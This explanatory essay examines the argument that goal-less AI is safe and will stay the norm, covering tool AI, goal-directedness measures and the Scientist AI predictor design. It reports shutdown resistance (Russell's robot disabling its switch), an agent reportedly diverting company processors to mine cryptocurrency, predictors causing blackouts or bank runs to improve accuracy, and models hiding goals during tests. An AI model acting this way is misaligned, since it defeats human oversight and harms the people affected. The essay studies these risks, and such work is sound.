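# Whether non-agentic AI would be safe, and whether advanced AI will stay non-agentic

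## The argument and its two premises

Non-agentic AI is artificial intelligence that answers questions or displays information without pursuing goals. Agentic AI systems, usually called agents, pursue goals by acting over many steps with little human direction. The best-known arguments that advanced AI could endanger humanity concern a capable machine whose goal conflicts with what people want. One common reply is that AI has no goals, and so has no reason to turn against people.

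The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gave this reply in a blunt form in a 2023 essay for his firm, a16z. AI "doesn't want, it doesn't have goals", Andreessen wrote, and will no more come alive than a toaster will. The idea is older than that. *Godseed* (2014) dismissed the existential risk from badly programmed agents partly on the ground that most AI programs, speech and face recognition among them, are not agents in the first place. Set out in full, the reasoning takes three lines:

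1. If advanced AI systems have no goals, they will not cause a catastrophe by acting against human interests.
2. Advanced AI systems will in fact have no goals.
3. So the risk that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe by acting against human interests is negligible.

Line 1 is a conditional claim about a kind of machine, and line 2 is a forecast. The argument has the form "if A, then B; A; therefore B", so it is valid, and anyone who accepts both premises has to accept the conclusion. But doubt about either premise weakens the argument's support for the conclusion. Someone who is 90% sure of each premise can get only 80% confidence from the argument that no such catastrophe will happen, because in the worst case the two 10% chances of error don't overlap and add up to 20%.

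The conclusion also covers only the danger from AI systems that act against human interests. The argument does not address the danger of a terrorist using a very capable AI tool.

### The basic terms

Today's general-purpose AI systems are built around a language model, a very large network of adjustable numbers that developers train on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. Given the words "the kettle has started to", the model assigns probabilities to possible continuations, and training adjusts the numbers so that the real continuation gets a higher probability next time. To write, the model picks a likely next piece of text, adds it to what is already there and predicts again. A model with only this sort of training is a predictor, meaning that it is trained only to estimate what is true or what comes next.

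After the prediction stage, developers usually train the model further with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earned reward. The reward may come from people who rate the model's answers, or from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests. This moves the model away from imitating text that people wrote and towards doing whatever gets results.

That difference matters for the forecast because a system may become goal-directed, choosing outputs for the outcomes it expects them to bring about, without anyone having planned it. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, now works on designs that would avoid this. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) trace the main danger to "learned implicit agency", goal-directed behaviour that no designer specified. They suspect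 that both stages of training contribute to it. Training a system to imitate human text plausibly gives it human drives, and rewarding it for pleasing evaluators then favours outputs that steer people over outputs that simply inform them.

A language model on its own only produces text. To make it do things, developers wrap it in a scaffold, ordinary code that feeds the model inputs, carries out the instructions it writes and repeats. Suppose the model writes an instruction to search a website for flights. The scaffold runs the search, pastes the results under the instruction and calls the model again, which may now write an instruction to book a seat. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) points out that this loop would work even around a model with no goals. Someone only has to keep asking the model what one should do to achieve a given goal,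 act on the answer and feed back what happened. The model and the loop around it together form an agent, even though the model itself is still a predictor.

Tool AI and oracle are two older terms for systems that leave action to people. A tool AI works out and displays information or options, and a person takes every action. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, used Google Maps as the model case in a 2012 critique, which a forum member reposted as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*. Google Maps scores possible routes and shows the best one, which the driver is free to ignore. On Karnofsky's account, a tool and an agent can both start by calculating which action would score highest, but the tool then displays that action while the agent carries it out. An oracle is an AI confined to answering questions, whether or not it has internal goals.

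The fear of agents rests largely on instrumental convergence, the thesis that most goals give a capable agent reason to seek survival, resources and control, even if it has no malice or survival instinct. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a research organisation that expects superhuman AI to end in human extinction unless governments intervene. MIRI's *The Problem* argues that a system is more likely to achieve almost any goal if it is still running, so a shutdown is an obstacle. If the goal is to move a ball up a hill, a person who interferes is in the way, just as a wall would be.

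Writers on AI risk usually call the resulting catastrophe loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines this as general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, and notes that experts disagree widely about how likely it is. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes both people passively ceding control and AI systems actively undermining it in pursuit of their own goals. The three-line argument concerns the active kind. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) also allows for an AI that is unpredictable but has no goal, though it sets that case aside.

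### What would count as evidence

Instrumental convergence explains much of the appeal of the conditional claim. If goals are what give a machine reason to resist people, a machine without goals has no such reason. But the fact that agents are dangerous does not entail that everything else is safe. Removing the goals removes one well-understood cause of danger, and a defender of the conditional claim has to show that no other cause would make non-agentic AI dangerous.

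Evidence that non-agentic AI would be safe has to come from how systems behave. Researchers can test a predictor for signs that it slants its answers to influence people, or try to prove that a given training procedure will rarely produce one that does. Bengio and colleagues (2026) attempt to prove that, under stated assumptions, the training they recommend has only a small probability of producing a dangerous predictor. The proof does not depend on whether anyone adopts the design, and they say plainly that their guarantees do not stop people from using the predictor as part of an agent.

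The forecast that advanced AI will stay non-agentic needs evidence about what people will build and what training will produce, intentionally or not. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) sets out the standard argument for AI risk before criticizing it. The argument's first premise, that any given superhuman system is likely to be goal-directed, is close to the opposite of the forecast. Grace lists three reasons people give for expecting this. Goal-directed behaviour is likely to be valuable, for instance economically. Training may produce it by accident. And "coherence arguments" may imply that a system with some goal-directedness will become more strongly goal-directed over time. Whether these reasons are sound has no bearing on whether a system without goals would be safe.

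MIRI goes further and holds that solving problems over a long time horizon is essentially the same thing as goal-oriented behaviour. If that is right, developers' intentions hardly matter, because any AI that can see a large project through will have goals. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) grants that superhuman performance may not strictly require an agent, but predicts that the systems with the most impact will probably be fully autonomous agents anyway, because there is economic and practical pressure to take people out of the loop. So the forecast could fail either because goals are unavoidable in a capable system or because people build them in even though they could be avoided.

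Karnofsky's 2012 critique argues for the two premises separately. Karnofsky wrote that a general AI in tool mode would be "far more safe" than one in agent mode, since it would have no reason to trick its user. Karnofsky also thought the tool should be "our default picture" of future AI, since practically all existing software could run that way and usually did. Because this expectation extrapolates from the software of 2012, new software can prove it wrong without affecting the safety claim, which rests on how a tool works.

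### Who accepts which premise

Since a person can accept either premise without the other, there are four positions to take.

| | Accepts the forecast | Rejects the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| **Accepts the conditional claim** | Andreessen, in the essay for a16z | Bengio and colleagues, for the most part |
| **Rejects the conditional claim** | No prominent defender | Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of MIRI, roughly |

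Bengio's place in the table surprises people who know him mainly for his warnings. His 2025 paper proposes Scientist AI, a predictor that explains the world and has no preferences about what happens, and calls it safe by design. It also describes numerous actors racing to build powerful agents.

Yudkowsky fits his cell only roughly. *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research*, a post by Steve on the forum LessWrong, credits Yudkowsky with the objection that nobody knows how to make and operate a highly capable oracle safely. Karnofsky's critique quotes an earlier remark of Yudkowsky's that an AI needs goals even to decide how to think. Taken strictly, that is a doubt about whether a superhuman question-answerer could lack goals at all, which is somewhat different from saying that one without goals would be dangerous.

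No well-known person holds the position in the bottom left cell, but others may. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 people with machine learning experience whether they agreed with the forecast, worded as "Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives", and 37% did. In the same survey, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The two figures add up to 114%, so if everyone answered both questions, at least 14% agreed with both statements. Some of them may have been thinking of misuse, which the conditional claim does not cover.

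Respondents who expected AI to be a tool also tended to think that people overstate catastrophic risk. This is consistent with their reasoning along the three lines above, but Field did not ask about the conditional claim, and a correlation would not establish how anyone reasoned. Many respondents knew little about the opposing argument, and 63% had either never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it. These percentages are rough because the sample is small, with about a tenth of the people Field emailed replying.

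### How much each premise is worth

Hardly anyone is certain about either premise, and a table of acceptances and rejections hides that. Let *p* be the probability that somebody builds advanced AI agents. Let *r*(agents) be the probability of catastrophe if somebody does, and *r*(no agents) the probability if nobody does. Then:

Risk = *p* × *r*(agents) + (1 − *p*) × *r*(no agents)

In their strongest forms, the conditional claim means that *r*(no agents) is zero, and the forecast means that *p* is zero. If both are true, the risk is zero, which is the conclusion of the three-line argument.

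If the conditional claim is completely true, a world without agents carries no risk of catastrophe. But suppose that agents are likely, with *p* at 0.9, and that a world with them has a one in ten chance of catastrophe. The total risk is then 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0, or 9%. If a world without agents were just as dangerous as a world with them, the total would be 10%, so the truth of the conditional claim lowers the risk by only one percentage point.

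The concession lowers the risk far more for somebody who expects few agents. With *p* at 0.1 and the other numbers unchanged, it takes the risk from 10% to 1%. The effect of the forecast also depends on the concession. If AI without goals were as dangerous as AI with them, the risk would stay at 10% however confident one was in the forecast.

The numbers are illustrative. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also calculates an overall risk from component probabilities, four in its case, and describes its inputs as rough guesses. The expert estimates of total risk it collects range from 0%, by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to almost 100%, by Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. A reader can put in any value for *r*(agents). If *r*(no agents) is zero, the total risk is *p* × *r*(agents), so for anyone who thinks agents are dangerous, it depends almost entirely on *p*.

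### A forecast about every developer

It is easy to set *p* too low, because the forecast covers all advanced AI systems. Even if one company builds only tools, a single competitor that builds an advanced agent makes the forecast false.

Suppose that 20 developers can build advanced AI, and that each independently has a 90% chance of building only tools. The chance that all 20 build only tools is 0.9^20, or about 12%, so *p* is about 88%. For a 90% chance that all 20 build only tools, each would need about a 99.5% chance of doing so.

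The figures are again invented, and treating the developers' choices as independent is a simplification, since real developers hire from one another, sell to the same customers and answer to some of the same governments. If all 20 always made the same choice, the chance that they all built only tools would be 90%, and a law that bound them all might bring the real figure closer to that. Rivalry can also push them all toward building agents, since one firm's successful agent gives the others a reason to build their own.

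Writers saw the difficulty well before the current generation of systems. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reports the engineer Eric Drexler's view that a general AI need not be an agent. But it also cites a worry from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the essayist Gwern that even if a safe tool is possible, people may not be able to resist building an agent, especially when several organisations are competing. Steve likewise treats this coordination problem and the doubt about whether oracles are safe as separate objections.

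Karnofsky had already heard a version of this argument in 2012, from people who said that some team would choose an agent to outrun the rest. He answered that the proper remedy would be security measures to stop anyone from launching an unsafe agent. That answer is reasonable and does not undermine the conditional claim. But if the forecast needs security measures to come true, it is no longer a reason to think the risk is negligible without them.

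## What it means for an AI to have no goals

The three-line argument works only if "goals" means the same thing in both premises. A navigation app has no ambitions, but all its calculations serve to find a fast route, so whether it has a goal depends on the definition. Some definitions that make it easy to believe the forecast that advanced AI will have no goals also make false the conditional claim that AI would be safe if it had none.

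### Displaying an action and carrying it out

Karnofsky separated tools from agents with two short sets of instructions. As *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* gives them, a tool's instructions amount to this:

1. Work out which action scores highest on some measure, using the data at hand.
2. Show the user that action, its likely effects and other actions that score well.

A tool calculates which action would score highest and reports the result, whereas an agent makes the same calculation and then takes the action. Karnofsky concluded that it is a category error to say a tool "wants" something, because neither of its steps is an instruction to raise the score in the real world. If more data would improve the answer, the tool can report that too and leave someone else to collect it.

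All of this assumes that programmers can separate step 1 from step 2, as Karnofsky acknowledged. They can in ordinary software, because they write both steps themselves. But a language model's steps come from training, which shapes the whole network at once, and no line of code separates working out the answer from choosing the words. If training has favoured answers that produce a certain reaction in the user, the wording is itself an action with a purpose, carried out when the answer is displayed. Developers can still refuse to connect the model to a booking system, which takes away most of its means of acting, but the model might still choose its words for their effects.

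### The three pillars of agency

Researchers at LawZero, where Bengio and others are developing Scientist AI, distinguish a system's means of acting from whether it has goals. *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, divides agency into three pillars that each come in degrees: affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence. Affordances are the actions open to a system. A scale can only display a weight, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. Goal-directedness is a system's capacity to prefer some outcomes to others and to favour behaviour that leads to the ones it prefers. Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge efficiently and use it, which includes learning, memory and reasoning.

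One test for goal-directedness is whether a system prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess engine prefers winning to losing, so it is goal-directed by this test. A program that sorts medical scans into healthy and diseased has no preference if its developers train it only to match the probabilities in the data. If they give one category double weight, it leans towards that category and so has a weak preference. A language model trained only for prediction has no preference either, though developers can easily give it one with a scaffold or further training. Even without those, it often behaves like an agent because it imitates people, who are agents.

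Bengio and colleagues claim in their 2025 paper that an AI needs all three pillars to pose the dangers they describe, so removing any one would deal with most kinds of loss of control. Fornasiere and colleagues write, a little more cautiously, that removing one substantially reduces the risk. Karnofsky's tool mainly removes affordances. Scientist AI would also remove goal-directedness, if its training works as its designers intend.

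These two approaches can classify the same program differently. Karnofsky's examples of tools include Rybka, a chess program, whereas Fornasiere and colleagues use a chess engine to illustrate goal-directedness. Both can be right, because Karnofsky was asking what the program does with its best move and they are asking how it picks one. A program that has no goals in the sense that it only displays its best moves may still have preferences about outcomes. So even if advanced AI will only display its best moves, and systems with no preferences about outcomes are safe, it doesn't follow that advanced AI will be safe.

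### Goals in behaviour and goals in the machinery

Interpretationism is a permissive philosophical account of what it takes to have goals. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) associates it with Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson. Roughly, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if its behaviour is well explained by supposing that it has them and is rational. By this standard, people have goals but apples don't.

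Things much simpler than people may also meet the conditions for having goals. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) notes that some versions of the view might credit thermometers with beliefs and desires. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) discusses the thermostat. On a common account, a thermostat is an agent if it has a boundary, originates its own actions, has a goal and adjusts its outputs to pursue that goal. But an observer could draw the boundary in several ways, and could describe the goal as keeping the room at 20 degrees or as keeping only the sensor at 20 degrees. Those two goals would require different outputs if somebody held a candle to the sensor.

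*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a stricter test: an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world in a different way. A rock that blocks a pipe isn't an agent, because it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider. A thermostat isn't one either, because if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, it would still switch the cooler on in a cold room. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. The paper reaches the same verdict on most systems trained by reinforcement learning. The trained policy is frozen and won't adapt, but the training process would have produced a different policy if the system's actions had had different effects.

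That verdict is less clear for a current language model. Its network is also frozen, but if a user tells it that the heater now cools, it may give different instructions. Kenton and colleagues count people as agents partly because people adapt when suitably informed, and by that standard a frozen model that can read has some claim to being an agent.

Other researchers look for goals inside the network. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) count an internal state as a goal only if it forms before the action, can be carried out in different ways, and lasts while the action is under way. They gave a coding model lists of two to four small jobs, such as checking a list of words for palindromes, and found that 122 attention heads, components that move information from one part of a text to another, carried a description of the next job. They could read that description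 in plain language about 60% of the time at the end of the preceding line, and over 90% of the time three pieces of text before the code for that job began. When they copied the state into a program in another programming language, the model usually began the same job there, with different code.

But blinding those 122 heads left the model's performance largely intact. Performance fell sharply only when the researchers blinded a wider set of 250, so the model evidently has other routes to the same information. Models of this size also did not reliably keep to a goal when they met obstacles. The experiment is therefore good evidence for short-lived goals that come from a prompt, but it provides little evidence about ambitions.

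Bengio and colleagues say that a goal-directed system needs a persistent state to keep track of what it has chosen to value. A standard language model can't carry an internal state forward as it writes a long text. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model instead keeps rereading the task in its prompt, compares it with the progress so far, and works on what remains. If they are right, the persistent state can be text outside the network.

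Examining a system's internal activity is useful because its behaviour can mislead in both directions. A system may have a goal but lack the ability to achieve it, and one with a hidden goal may behave well during a test because that serves the goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which a language model navigated a grid. When it needed a key to open a door, it fetched the key and reached its destination every time. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs. This behaviour alone doesn't show whether the model had a weak preference for keys or was merely confused. The researchers also recovered a rough map of the model's position and destination from its internal activity, and its moves broadly fitted that map.

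### Measuring goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a number, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). Their example is a mouse with cheese either to its left or to its right. The mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. MEG measures how much better one can predict its moves by assuming that it wants cheese than by guessing at random. For a single decision with *n* options:

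MEG = the maximum, over predictions *m*, of the average of [log *m*(action) − log(1/*n*)]

The average is over what the mouse actually does. Each *m* is a prediction for a mouse that wants cheese and has a certain level of skill. The prediction is otherwise as random as possible, to avoid assuming anything else about the mouse. The first logarithm is higher the more probability *m* gave to the mouse's actual move. The second is the score for guessing with equal probability on every option.

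The best prediction for this mouse is an 80% chance of moving towards the cheese. Using natural logarithms, that prediction scores 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or −0.50, on average. Giving each option a 50% chance scores log 0.5, or −0.69, so MEG is the difference, 0.19. MEG would be 0.69, the maximum for two options, if the mouse always went to the cheese, and 0 if it moved at random. For several decisions, MEG is the sum of their contributions.

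A MEG score is always relative to an outcome the researcher picks. If that outcome is the system's own actions, every system that acts predictably gets the maximum score, because one can always say that it wanted to do exactly what it did. MacDermott and colleagues therefore warn that measuring a language model against the text it produces would not be very informative. The researcher has to pick a later outcome, such as what readers do after reading the text. But the researcher may not think of the outcome that matters, and the score will then be misleadingly low, so a low score can't prove that a system has no goals.

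A clumsy system that tries hard also scores low. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, correct for this by comparing a model with what it could have done:

Goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result within its abilities − random result)

In the spring of 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested the goal-directedness of eight models, using tasks such as stacking the two tallest blocks a model could find. To use invented figures, if random picks give a tower of 15 cm and a model could reach 17 cm by making full use of its ability to measure, a tower of 16 cm earns it a score of 0.5. Most of the models scored below 1, often because they didn't measure the blocks enough times. Developers have since replaced those models several times over, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems. The measure also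 covers only how fully a model pursues a goal that somebody has assigned, so a model that neglected its task for a purpose of its own would get a low score.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any numerical measure of goal-directedness can be objective. A mouse heading for a piece of cheese might be after that piece, any cheese or relief from hunger, and its path may fit all three. They conclude that a measurement shows only how well a formal model fits the system. This is a serious problem for judging whether an AI has goals in general, but less serious for narrower questions, such as whether a model changes its answer when a truthful one would get it shut down.

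### Four readings of "no goals"

People who say that AI has no goals may mean at least four things:

1. It has no goals at all, so it never chooses an output for the outcome it expects.
2. It has no goals beyond those that people give it.
3. It has no drive to survive or dominate.
4. It has no lasting goals that carry over from one task to the next.

The claim that non-agentic AI would be safe is most plausible if "non-agentic" means having no goals at all, because instrumental convergence applies only to systems that have goals. But this definition also makes the forecast that advanced AI will stay non-agentic least plausible, since a single advanced system that chooses its outputs for their results would refute it.

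Survival and resources can be as useful to an AI pursuing a goal people gave it as to one pursuing a goal it developed itself. This means that a forecast that AI will have only the goals people give it, though easier to defend than a forecast that it will have none, doesn't rule out that AI will seek both. People may also give an AI a different goal from the one they intended. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that was usually at the end of a video-game level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end of the level.

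Andreessen compares AI to a toaster that will never come alive, which suggests that AI has no survival drive. Engineers may well never build one in, although a model could pick up something similar by imitating people, most of whom want to stay alive. In any case, instrumental convergence doesn't depend on a built-in drive.

A chat assistant that forgets each conversation can be described as an AI without lasting goals. Forgetting rules out some long-term schemes, but a single task may also be long. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) separates preference rigidity (having the same preferences from task to task) from goal persistence (continuing to pursue a goal despite obstacles by changing strategy). A system could be very persistent during a month-long project and keep nothing from it afterwards.

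The three-line argument fails when someone defends the conditional claim for systems with no goals at all, then defends the forecast by saying that AI has no survival drive. Both may be true, but a system without a survival drive can have other goals. To match that version of the conditional claim, the forecast has to be that advanced AI will have no goals at all.

### The model, the scaffold and the population

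A system can also have goals that one of its parts lacks. LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* distinguishes explicit agency, where the push to finish a task comes from the visible loop around the model, from the implicit agency that training leaves inside the model. *How to Count AIs* (2026) likewise observes that models seem to internalise the pursuit of goals when developers train them extensively to achieve objectives.

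So the statement that a language model only predicts text may be true of the raw model, false after further training, and irrelevant once the model is placed in a scaffold. Removing the loop also removes only explicit agency. LawZero's example of implicit agency is an agent at the Chinese company Alibaba that, according to its researchers, opened a connection to an outside address and diverted company processors to mining cryptocurrency. LawZero concedes that such findings tend to reveal unintended drives without identifying their source.

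*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) defines an agentic system by the interaction of humans, agents and their environment, so agency can belong to the whole population of deployed systems and the people who use and replace them, not just to a single program. The test that Kenton and colleagues propose supports the same view. Each model in use may be frozen, but companies withdraw products that get poor results and train new ones, so the population adapts as the thermostat's designers would. Even good evidence that one model has no goals therefore only slightly supports the forecast that advanced AI will stay non-agentic.

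### Six test cases

The table applies these distinctions to six systems. Many of the entries are judgements that a reasonable person could dispute.

| | Thermostat | Google Maps | Chess engine | Raw language model | Chat assistant | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Displays its choice or carries it out** | Carries it out | Displays | Either | Displays text | Mostly displays | Carries it out |
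| **Affordances** | One switch | A screen | Moves on a board | Text | Text, often web search | Files, commands, often the internet |
| **Prefers some outcomes** | Barely | Ranks routes only | Yes, winning | No | To some degree | Yes |
| **Intelligence** | Almost none | Narrow | Narrow | Broad | Broad | Broad |
| **Assuming a goal predicts it well** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only by way of the writer it imitates | Often | Yes |
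| **Would adapt if its actions had other effects** | No | Not without its engineers | If someone gives it the new rules | If the prompt describes the change | If the user explains the change | Often, from error messages |
| **No goals at all** | Disputed | True | False | True, except by imitation | Doubtful | False |
| **None beyond those given** | True | True | True | True, except by imitation | Doubtful | Doubtful |
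| **No drive to survive or dominate** | True | True | True | True, except by imitation | Disputed | Disputed |
| **No lasting goals across tasks** | Has only one task | True | True | True | Mostly true without memory | Depends on what the scaffold saves |
| **Where any goal comes from** | Its designers | Its engineers' scoring rule | Its programmers or training | The text it continues | Training and the user | Training, the task and the scaffold |

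The thermostat and the chess engine have goals on several definitions, but people don't fear them because the thermostat has almost no intelligence and the chess engine can only play chess. Sceptics can fairly use them to show that a goal alone isn't dangerous. Google Maps is the best example of a useful system with no goals, but it is weak evidence about a general system produced by training, because it is narrow and programmers wrote it step by step.

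Chat assistants are the hardest systems to classify as having or lacking goals. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) argues that the answer depends on whether a chatbot's outputs are stable enough to be best explained as promoting goals. A chatbot that argues for whatever its user suggests has unstable opinions, but it may consistently try to please. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* sees the beginnings of a goal in that tendency, because training a model to please people trains it to "care" about the consequences of what it writes.

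### Products sold as agents

The word "agent" on a product is a poor guide to whether it has goals. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven definitions from computer science. The oldest, from a 1995 textbook, covers anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it, which would include a thermostat. A 2023 definition requires actions that consistently contribute to goals over an extended period, in ways nobody specified in advance. Companies have had commercial reasons to use the word broadly, and the software firm Salesforce set a target of a billion deployed agents by the end of 2025.

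Kasirzadeh and Gabriel distinguish agents that merely execute predefined workflows from those that act independently. A customer-service "agent" might read a complaint, sort it into one of five categories and send the matching form letter. A language model does the reading, but a programmer has fixed every step and the software never has to find another way to an outcome, so instrumental convergence doesn't apply to it. By contrast, a product that its maker calls an assistant might take a loosely worded request, work on it for hours with access to a company's files and try a new approach whenever one fails. This product is an agent in the sense relevant to the risk argument, since staying switched on and getting wider permissions would both help it finish.

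Sales figures for "agents" can therefore overstate how agentic AI has already become, and a company's assurance that it sells only assistants can understate it. It is more useful to know who chooses the system's next step, how long it runs before a person checks its work, and what it has permission to change.

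## The case that an AI without goals would be safe

### Why the takeover argument needs a goal

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, illustrates instrumental convergence with a simple calculation. A robot receives a reward of 1 for fetching coffee, and nothing else affects its reward. A person will switch it off on the way with probability *p*, but the robot can disable the switch before it sets out.

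- Expected reward if it leaves the switch alone: (1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × 0 = 1 − *p*
- Expected reward if it disables the switch: 1

Disabling the switch therefore raises the robot's expected reward by *p*. If *p* is 1%, the gain is only 0.01, but a robot that maximises its reward will take even a gain that small. The arithmetic is the same in Russell's own version, where the robot has a button that switches off the person, and in any other case where the robot has a reward it could still lose.

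In an online debate with Russell in 2019, Yann LeCun answered that designers would have to be remarkably foolish to leave out safeguards, and that the robot would have no reason to protect itself once it had delivered the coffee. A safeguard can work. If the designers subtract a penalty *c* for touching the switch, the robot disables it only when *p* is greater than *c*. But they would also have to think of every other way the robot could avoid a shutdown, such as locking the kitchen door. LeCun's point about the delivered coffee supports the claim that an AI would be safe if it had no goals. The robot's only reason to resist shutdown is the reward it has yet to receive, so a machine with no reward to receive would have no such reason.

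Now suppose developers score a predictor on ten years of rainfall records. Its score depends on the probabilities it assigns and the figures in the records. Disabling a switch changes neither, so the gain is zero for every value of *p*.

This only works if the records are already complete. Suppose the developers scored the system on how well it predicted next year's electricity demand, and it had some way to affect demand. It could then improve its score by causing a blackout, which would make demand very easy to predict. Bengio and colleagues noted in 2025 that an AI maximising its long-term accuracy might do well by making the world more predictable.

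The rainfall example shows that training doesn't reward the predictor for resisting shutdown, but training can produce traits that nobody rewarded, so the finished network might still have a goal. Scientist AI is an attempt to make that very unlikely.

### Turning claims into records of claims

Bengio told the careers charity 80,000 Hours that Scientist AI would use the same raw text as today's language models, but developers would convert it before training. In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues call this step contextualization. It marks every record as either a factual observation or a communication act. A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a program that someone has run, or a proven statement. A communication act records that a particular source said something at a particular time and place. Nearly all ordinary text would be marked as a communication act.

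One of their examples is a web page on which the Flat Earth Society claims that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. A language model trained on this page learns to write similar text. Scientist AI would instead be given the true statement that the Flat Earth Society made this claim in 2025.

Contextualization should also keep the predictor from picking up human drives. When a language model is trained on a novel in which a character begs for their life, it learns to produce such pleas. Scientist AI would learn to explain why the novel contains the plea, though it would still have to model the character to do so. LawZero cites a finding by the AI company Anthropic that training on text that mentions bad behaviour makes a model more likely to behave that way, and expects contextualization to prevent this.

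On most questions about history, psychology or politics, the data contain claims and hardly any verified facts. The design therefore requires the system, whenever someone in the data claims X, to consider "X is true" as one possible cause of the claim and give it a probability. Users can then ask how likely X is to be true, whereas a language model can only predict what a person would say about X.

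So far, contextualization is a list of requirements without a finished algorithm. Sorting errors could be serious, because if a false claim were filed as an observation, the system would treat it as certain. Bengio and colleagues propose filing anything doubtful as a communication act and checking the data for suspicious observations.

### Approximating a Bayesian posterior

The predictor's training target is a Bayesian posterior, the probability a statement should have once one has combined a starting estimate, the prior, with the evidence. Suppose that a bridge is closed on 10% of days. When it is closed, there is an 80% chance that a certain resident will post about it online. When it is open, there is a 5% chance that the resident will wrongly post that it is closed. After such a post, the probability that the bridge is closed is:

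(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.64

If the post comes from a ferry operator who wants customers, and who would claim that the bridge was closed on half the days when it was open, the answer is very different:

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 0.15

The post's wording is the same in both cases, but the posterior differs because it depends on who wrote the post and why. This is why contextualization keeps the source of each claim.

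Scientist AI would apply the same rule to whole theories of how the world works. In the 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues give each theory a weight that depends on how short it is and how well it explains the data:

Weight of a theory ∝ 2^(−length in bits) × probability of the data if the theory is true

Ten extra bits make a theory 1,024 times less likely at the outset, so a complicated theory has to explain the data much better than a simple one to get as much weight. To answer a question, the system takes a weighted average of all the theories' answers. If two theories have equal weight, and one gives a 90% chance that a drug is harmful while the other gives 0%, the answer is 45%. Ordinary training may settle on either theory, since both fit the data equally well, and half the time the resulting model would give a 0% chance of harm.

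Nobody can list every theory, so a neural network has to approximate the average over them. Its training error is zero only if all its answers match the posterior, and more computing power should bring them closer to it. Bengio and colleagues contrast this with current systems, which they see becoming more prone to deception as developers use more computing power.

A predictor that matches the posterior is honest in the narrow sense that its answers depend on the prior and the data, not on the effects those answers would have. It can still be wrong. If every available study of a drug missed the same side effect, an honest predictor would probably miss it too.

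### The explainer

A question about the bridge may depend on facts that the question doesn't mention, such as whether there has been a flood. In the 2026 design, a second trained component, the explainer, proposes a few such unobserved statements. The predictor then judges how likely each one is and what would follow from it. If it gives flood damage a 30% chance, and thinks the bridge is 95% likely to be closed with damage and 5% likely without it, its answer is:

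0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.32

The system can repeat this with several sets of statements and average the results. The explainer plays no part in judging whether its suggestions are true. Fornasiere and colleagues describe the arrangement as a generator checked by a neutral estimator, which is meant to allow creative thinking without compromising safety.

People can see part of the reasoning behind an answer by reading the explainer's statements. But a network may also contain knowledge that its statements never express. Researchers call the problem of extracting this knowledge "eliciting latent knowledge", and Bengio and colleagues say that they have only partly solved it. Bengio argues in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that a partial solution is enough for safety, because the system's confident answers would be trustworthy even if it withheld some of what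 it knows.

### Consequence invariance

A training process is consequence-invariant if it never favours one candidate model over another because of the real-world effects of their answers. This rules out reinforcement learning from users' ratings, because a rating is an effect the answer has on a person.

It also rules out some less obvious practices. Developers usually save many versions of a model during training and release the best one. Suppose one version tends to forecast bank runs, and depositors who read its forecasts rush to withdraw their money, so the forecasts come true. If the developers chose the version whose forecasts were most accurate after release, they would select a model that causes bank runs. Bengio and colleagues therefore require developers to choose using only the fixed data.

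The predictor may still learn to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers. Training can penalise it for forecasting a bank run badly, but can't reward it for causing or preventing one. If a run happens, developers may include it in a later model's training data like any other event.

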